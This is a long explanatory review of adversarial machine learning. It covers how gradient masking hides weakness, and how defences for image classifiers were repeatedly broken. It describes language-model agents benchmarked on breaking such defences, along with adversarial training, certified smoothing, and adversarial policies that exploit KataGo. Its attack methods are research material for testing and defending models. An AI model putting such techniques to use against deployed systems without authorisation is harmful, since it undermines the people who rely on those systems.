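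*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the fragile features help a network that learns from labelled images, but help much less under other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The paper suggests that these features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. It also found that networks trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt "robust" images mostly failed against stronger attacks. This weakens the experiment with those images, but does not affect the result with the wrong labels.

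### How a defence can hide the gradient

A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the model any more robust. For example, a classifier might have a single feature, a brightness x between 0 and 1, and output "light" if x is at least 0.5. An attacker who starts at 0.42 has to add 0.08 to get that output. The classifier's score rises steadily with x, so the gradient shows which way to change x.

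Now suppose the defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The score then rises in steps, staying at 0.4 for every x between 0.35 and 0.45. The gradient at 0.42 is zero, so neither the one-step attack nor projected gradient descent changes the image. A tester who tried only those attacks would report perfect robustness. But 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so a change of 0.04 now fools the classifier, half the change needed before the defence.

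This is gradient masking, and an attacker can get round it in several ways:

- Try a few nearby values and look at the answers.
- Attack the classifier without rounding and transfer the result.
- Keep the rounding when computing the answer but ignore it when computing the gradient.

Some defences instead change each input at random, which makes the gradient noisy, but an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

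Biggio and colleagues observed a natural case of masking in 2013. Their attack evaded linear PDF detectors almost every time after adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their output was nearly flat in many places, which stopped the attack after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often.

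### Four rounds of defence and attack

In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed **defensive distillation**, which trains a second network on the probabilities a first network produces. During training, both networks divide their scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. After training, the temperature returns to 1. With two labels and a temperature of 20, a label whose score leads by 60 points gets a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 1, the same lead gives a probability so close to 1 that the software may round it to exactly 1 and compute a gradient of zero. On one network, the defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to under 0.5%.

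Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation by working with the model's scores before their conversion to probabilities. Their attack succeeded every time, with or without distillation. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) treats this result as the start of the arms race between attacks and defences. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test defences against strong optimisation attacks, and to check whether images that fool an undefended model with high confidence also fool the defended one.

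Other researchers tried to **detect adversarial images** and reject them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors, mainly by crafting images to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Several detectors relied on statistical differences that appeared in MNIST digits but not in colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers proposing a detector attack it together with the classifier, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and publish their code.

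In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at **ICLR**, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks beat six of these completely and one partly. The three researchers also listed warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one, although the repeated attack should be stronger.
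- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although it uses less information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, although it could replace the whole image.
- Random search finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.

By 2020 most authors knew that they should test their defences against adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues nevertheless broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, whose authors had all tried to run such tests. The tests often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or targeted a part of the system that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence should be tested with its own attack, which should be as simple as possible and target the weakest part. In the same year, other researchers released AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that is useful as a minimum test.

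The pattern continued despite these rules. In 2022 a team evaluated nine defences that adapt the input or the model during use, and found that none significantly improved on fixed defences. In 2024 Carlini reduced the robust accuracy of Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference, to zero by correcting one line of its evaluation code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues still found many robustness tests that used mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation.

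### Cleaning images with diffusion models

A more recent kind of defence tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. It adds enough random noise to drown out small changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the same type of model as GenCast. The cleaned picture should show the same object without the attacker's changes.

This defence is hard to test because, as with GenCast, the many random steps make the gradient hard to compute. Talluri describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier tests had computed the gradient incorrectly and often tried each image only once. With correct gradients and proper sampling, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote. A separate team reached the same conclusion with a method called DiffHammer.

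Testing each image only once can make a defence look much stronger than it is. If each altered image gets past the cleaning 30% of the time, such a test will show the defence stopping about 70% of attacks. But an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. A service that limits people to one try would be better protected. Talluri proposes a standard of at least 50 random draws per test.

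An attacker may not need the gradient of the cleaning process. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a black-box attack that succeeded 88.28% of the time on CIFAR-10 images protected by one diffusion-based cleaner. The same attack succeeded 65.40% of the time against JPEG compression, which removes fine detail with much less computation. New designs keep appearing, such as the network inspired by oscillations in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

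### Letting language models do the breaking

Experts can't examine every new defence by hand. AutoAdvExBench measures whether agents built on large language models could do it instead. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its clean accuracy. This is a rough measure, since a defence with 90% clean accuracy would count as broken at 40%, even if no attack could lower its accuracy further.

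Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could get only 46 papers' code to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Those papers supplied 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that Google had rewritten as exercises for a course, with simple code that is easy to analyse. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give these results in the version published at the ICML conference:

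| | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The earlier version, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. The best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form, obtained a usable gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 (21%). No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. One agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which did not help it find an attack.

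Most of the attacks that failed did so because of programming errors, so the defences that survived may be no more robust than the others. A successful attack also does not prove that a defence is worthless, because the benchmark may use a simplified version of the defence or poor settings.

The 37% also dates from mid-2025, and agents have become much better at software work since then. The public logs of the attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents could probably break a larger share.

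### Impossible, or badly tested?

The repeated failures could mean that robust image classifiers are impossible. Defences based on very different ideas have failed, and if fragile features help prediction, any training method that rewards only accuracy will use them. Some theory also suggests this, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns the main type of network used for images. The problem gets worse when the attacker has more options. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

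None of this proves that robustness is impossible. A result about most networks doesn't rule out unusual ones that a training method might be designed to find. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including one that gives the same answer everywhere near a training image. The hard part is training a network to do this. People also classify these altered images correctly and easily, so there is at least one robust way to do the task.

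Alternatively, the defences may never have worked, and their developers may have tested them badly. Many of the breaks support this view. Defensive distillation failed once attackers looked at the scores instead of the probabilities, and Sabre failed after a one-line correction. The list is also a biased sample, because attackers choose what to attack. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences partly because they were instructive.

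That bias doesn't make the remaining defences trustworthy. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence publishable, so many defences have probably never faced an independent attack. Most of the code they tried did not run, which makes the original claims hard to check.

Weak testing allowed so many false claims to be published, but the defences themselves probably had little robustness because many of them added rounding, noise, a detector or a cleaning step to a network trained on ordinary images, which left its fragile features in use. The two ICLR defences that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, which changes what the network learns. The record is therefore strong evidence against adding protection to an ordinary network, but much weaker evidence against training the network differently.

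## Image classifiers: adversarial training and proofs of robustness

Adversarial training trains a network on new attacks crafted against it throughout training. Networks trained this way have kept most of their measured robustness under later, stronger attacks. A second approach provides a certificate, which is a proof that no change to an image within a set size limit can alter its classification, but this approach reduces accuracy. Both defences address only limited changes to an image.

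### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a network's average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss that remains after an attacker has altered each image in the worst permitted way:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here x is a training image, y its label, δ the change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. No formula gives the inner maximum for a network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent, the repeated gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 of the 255 grey levels. One round of training goes as follows:

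1. Take a batch of photographs and shift every pixel value at random by up to 8 levels.
2. Run seven attack steps of 2 levels each, clipping the result to the budget after every step.
3. Hold the altered photographs fixed and compute how their loss depends on each weight.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss, then attack the updated network with the next batch.

The third step can treat δ as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If δ is already the worst choice, a small change to it can't raise the loss further to first order, so the trainer can ignore how δ changes with the weights. Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

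The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Mądry and colleagues trained the same network in three ways:

| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under a one-step attack | Under a repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by a one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by a repeated attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the second row classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. It had learned to recognise the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces, and had no resistance to other attacks.

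Network size also affects how well adversarial training works. With the same training, a network about a tenth as wide reached only 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under attack. On handwritten digits, very small networks trained against the repeated attack gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

The main practical drawback of adversarial training is computing time, since every attack step needs its own pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing time for each iteration of training against a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for a whole training run.

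### A common test

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, the usual test of these models, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks:

- A version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step sizes and raises the ordinary loss.
- A second version that aims at nine wrong labels in turn. Its loss compares the network's scores in a way that doesn't change if the defender multiplies them all by a constant, so inflated scores like those of defensive distillation can't flatten the gradient.
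- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a different label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks succeed on different images. If one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 26 to 75, testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is at most 25%.

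*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks that the attacks have converged, and varied attacks. These features suited *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. They counted more than 3,000 papers on robustness, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Attacks designed for each defence would have been more thorough, but they take a long time and their results are hard to compare.

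A fixed test can be reliable only for some kinds of model. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the diffusion-based cleaners that proved far less robust under better attacks. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

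Some of the corrections are large. The k-Winners-Take-All defence kept 18.5% accuracy under standard AutoAttack but only 7.4% when the testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when it was attacked with images crafted on the network it was built from. By contrast, RobustBench lists 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, close to the 45.8% in their paper.

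### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The following entries from the leaderboard show how robust accuracy has risen at a budget of 8/255. All the models use adversarial training.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | Repeated attack during training |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | Larger network with extra photographs |
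| 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 100 million synthetic images instead |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 50 million better synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |

Other entries help separate the effects of data and size. In 2020 Sven Gowal and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10's own photographs and reached 57.1%. A year later, a network of the same design reached 66.1% with 100 million synthetic images, although the training method had also changed. With those images, a small network reached 58.5% and a medium one 63.4%. The extra data and the new method together added about nine points, and moving from the small network to the large one added about eight.

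Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to combine them. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For perfect synthetic images it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while E remains however large they get. The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computing, beat that 267-million-weight model by almost a point.

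The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 2024 record needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the fastest chips then available would take 3,000 years to do this. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and a better training method would change the estimate, but enlarging the current method alone is impractical.

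Some of the remaining error may come from flaws in the test. The attack fooled the 2024 model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then labelled those altered images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the object in the original label. On 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the model. Leaving out the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

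The sample was very small, with only three volunteers, all from the team that built the model. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the experiment doesn't measure how people would fare against an attack aimed at them. It does show that changes within an 8/255 budget can sometimes make such tiny pictures harder for people to recognize, so a perfect score on this test is the wrong goal.

Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 42.7% there.

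### A billion images for ImageNet

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the standard budget is 4/255. The first models on Croce and colleagues' list, from 2019 and 2020, had robust accuracies of 25% to 29%. A larger network reached 38.1% in 2020. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, reached 47.6% in 2022. The top model on the list has 59.7% robust accuracy and 78.6% clean accuracy.

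In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.0%, which the leaderboard doesn't include. The model, their largest, reached 83.9% on unaltered photographs. It had about a billion weights, five times as many as the earlier leaders, and they trained it on about 1.3 billion images from the web.

To reduce the computing needed, they did most of the training with two attack steps on copies of the images only 84 pixels wide. A much shorter stage then used larger images and three steps. The web images had captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each altered image to its caption. Training took about 12 times as much computing as the previous best model, and they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

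Their smaller experiments show that more varied data helps by itself. When they replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million training images with a collection ten times larger, keeping the network and the number of samples processed during training the same, clean accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% and accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) supplied that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench.

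The study's figures for robust accuracy don't match the leaderboard's ranking. Bunzel gives the best results under standard AutoAttack as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, both for models using MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. A stronger attack, which ignores the operation when computing the gradient, cuts these scores to 73.10% and 58.92%. The leaderboard ranks models by the lower figures, so the 73.71% model leads on CIFAR-10. The MeanSparse team had added their operation to that same model, so the addition made it slightly less robust against the stronger attack.

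The discrepancy doesn't affect the measurements of clean accuracy. The table gives the average shortfall of the robust models in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
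| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The third column overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. The last column is fairer, but about half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. It may also understate the loss for recent adversarially trained models. Many of these were trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary models didn't have and might also have benefited from.

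Comparing the same network after ordinary and adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points. Three transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scored between 80.4% and 82.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training, and eight to nine points lower after adversarial training. An organisation that rarely faces attacks could easily lose more from the extra errors than it gains in protection.

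### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Suppose each picture has one strong feature, which indicates the right label 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features that together almost always indicate the right label. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, but can reverse all the weak ones with tiny changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

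Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. In about 5% of unaltered pictures, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, and the weak ones are right. Because the classifier errs on only 1% of pictures, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the same kind of disagreement appears in 95% of pictures, but the strong feature is right. The inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

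The proof depends on the data having no robust features that are accurate enough on their own. Photographs seem to have such features, because people can usually label both the original and the altered picture. The difficulty with photographs may be learning these features from a limited number of examples.

Also in 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues split a model's error under attack into its clean error and the share of pictures that it classifies correctly until someone alters them. For the CIFAR-10 leader, these are 6.3% and 20.0%, which add up to 26.3%. Reducing the second part need not increase the first. In 2022 Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued that the usual definition of robustness creates some of the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it requires the same answer everywhere within the budget. The altered pictures that misled people suggest that this requirement is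 sometimes wrong.

The measurements are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Between 2018 and 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 models gained 6.5 points of clean accuracy and 29.7 points of robust accuracy. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, larger networks and data sets improved both. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, while the most robust model has 75.2% and 42.7%. MixedNUTS thus gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, although its robust figure comes from its developers' own adaptive attack.

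*RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks, an older architecture.

Anyone choosing a robust model today still has to accept some loss of accuracy. The 83.9% reached by Wang and colleagues is seven points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. Robustness appears to reduce accuracy when the network, data and computing are held fixed, and the loss appears to shrink with a larger network, more data and more computing. Nobody has yet shown that the loss can be eliminated at the standard budgets.

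### Robust models don't see as people do

If adversarial training taught networks to rely on the features that people use, the networks should also agree with people about unfamiliar pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet models. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

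Each of the four classifiers used in the search agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, about the 50% expected from choosing at random. The majority choice of the other viewers matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

That result is less damning than it looks, because the two classifiers in each pair always chose opposite labels, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people well while those paired with it did badly, but none did.

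A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models were no closer to human judgement than the others.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and their pictures were not confined to that range. Robust models share some human sensitivities, since attacks on them sometimes mislead people too. But a high score on RobustBench is no reason to expect human-like answers to unusual kinds of pictures.

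### A proof from added noise

AutoAttack can only show that four particular attacks failed, whereas randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack within an ℓ2 budget, including attacks not yet invented. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network assigns label A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and each other label to at most a share p_B. An attacker then shifts the image by δ, which has ℓ2 length r. To find how much the shares can change, we measure each noisy copy's position t along the direction of δ, starting from the original image. Before the attack, t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attack changes the mean to r but leaves the standard deviation and the distribution in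 directions perpendicular to δ unchanged.

The attack therefore makes copies with a large t more common and copies with a small t rarer. The worst case for the defender is a network that answers A exactly when t is below some cut-off c, because those are the copies that the attack makes rarest. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Then:

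- Before the attack, Φ(c/σ) = p_A, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
- After the attack, the share of A is at least Φ((c − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
- By the same argument with a region at large t, the share of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

The answer stays A as long as the first of these two shares is larger, which means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the certified radius

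R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16. If the network were less consistent, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, R would be 0.42.

The proof makes no assumption about how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. But the defender has to estimate p_A by sampling. If the network classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies as A, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993. At σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to about 1.9, however good the network is, and the defender has to run the network 100,000 times for one image. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it would also hide more of the image.

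### How much a certificate covers

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by the same amount produces a change whose ℓ2 length is √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a change of about 0.009 per value, or 2.3/255. An attacker could instead use the whole radius to change a single value by half its range. The radius of 1.16 allows about 5.3/255 per value when spread evenly, which is less than the standard budget of 8/255. Covering every attack within that budget would take a radius of 1.74.

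If a change is spread evenly across a picture, the same radius allows a smaller change to each value in a larger picture. An ImageNet photograph scaled to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of a grey level.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated radius. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who proved this form of the smoothing guarantee in 2019, certified 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. Similar cleaning had failed as a defence on its own, but here the proof covers the whole procedure, including the noise removal.

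To certify an answer against an ℓ∞ budget, the defender usually calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. After repeating this through every layer, the defender can certify the answer if the lowest possible score for the chosen label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep them narrow.

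One such model from 2020 appears on RobustBench, with a proven accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack lowers the model's accuracy to 32.6%, so the proven figure could be at most 0.4 points higher, but its clean accuracy is just 44.7%. Bohang Zhang and colleagues raised the proven figure to about 40% in 2022, with about 55% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model has a much higher robust accuracy, 73.7%, but a new attack could lower it.

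### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training often stops working against changes larger than those used in training. The digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but its accuracy fell abruptly when the changes were slightly larger. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell more gradually. A smoothing certificate likewise guarantees nothing beyond the radius R, although the prediction may stay the same.

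Training against attacks in one norm only partly protects against attacks in others. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against ℓ∞ attacks. It kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, but 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75. Tests with a new norm can also overstate robustness. Projected gradient descent found almost no successful ℓ2 attacks on the digit classifier, apparently because the network had learned to convert pixels to black or white, which masked its gradient. An attack that used only the network's predictions showed that the network was much less robust.

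Ordinary changes to a picture can be even harder for models to withstand. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that rotating or shifting a picture can fool state-of-the-art models. Even moving a picture one pixel to the left may change every pixel along a sharp edge by a hundred levels or more, far more than an 8/255 budget allows. Croce and colleagues show that heavy fog reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained ones to between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

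Neither kind of protection extends to a printed patch, because an attacker who can put a sticker on an object need not keep within the limits of either. If a sticker covers 1% of a 224 × 224 photograph and changes each value under it by half the brightness range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 19, nearly forty times the radius in the 71% certificate. Each affected value also moves by about 128 levels, whereas the ImageNet models were trained against changes of up to 4.

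## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

The rules of Go limit an attacker, as a norm limits how far a picture may be changed in the image experiments. The attacker can shape the position that a program has to judge only by making legal moves, and the program replies to each one. Even so, a program that plays far better than any human can lose almost every game to an opponent trained only to exploit it.

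### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network is trained to predict the chance of winning and the probability of each possible next move. The network's inputs are 22 features for each point on the board, such as the colour of any stone there, and 19 for the whole game, such as the rules in use. The program then searches by following promising lines of play, running the network on the positions they lead to, and choosing a move from the results. Go programmers measure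 the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, which is called self-play. Training adjusts the win estimates to match the results, and the move probabilities to match the moves that the search favoured. Self-play looks like a form of adversarial training because the program always faces an opponent trying to win, so one might expect it to remove any weakness that an opponent could exploit.

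### Training an opponent to exploit it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that expectation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their attacker has the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but it trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network on any position but has no access to its weights, so this is a gray-box attack.

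An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so it starts by playing an early, weak version of KataGo. As it begins to win, it faces stronger versions and then opponents that search more deeply.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computer programs use. The attacker won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test. Another attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness.

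### The cyclic attack

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows games in which the attack unfolds as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The attacker surrounds the loop from the outside, gradually filling its liberties.
4. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere.
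5. The attacker fills the loop's last liberty and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

During most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, while a later estimate was 10%.

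The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, who capture the group inside the loop. Since it still beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it must be exploiting a specific flaw instead of playing better Go.

People can exploit the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

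Two other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Those rates are low, but a member of the team pointed out in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a person who beat the world's top player 3.5% of the time would rank among the world's best 250. The team member, a self-described weak amateur, beat this attacker.

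### Practice on known positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attackers against later versions of KataGo. They report that more training raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing as went into the defended program. The 92% must have been measured with a fairly shallow search, because their retrained attackers won only 65% to 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

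Another attack, called the "gift" attack, doesn't involve loops. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally that would be harmless, because KataGo could capture a stone in return. But the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

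In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of this research, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games. The network had apparently learned that the shape is safe, which was true nearly everywhere in its training data.

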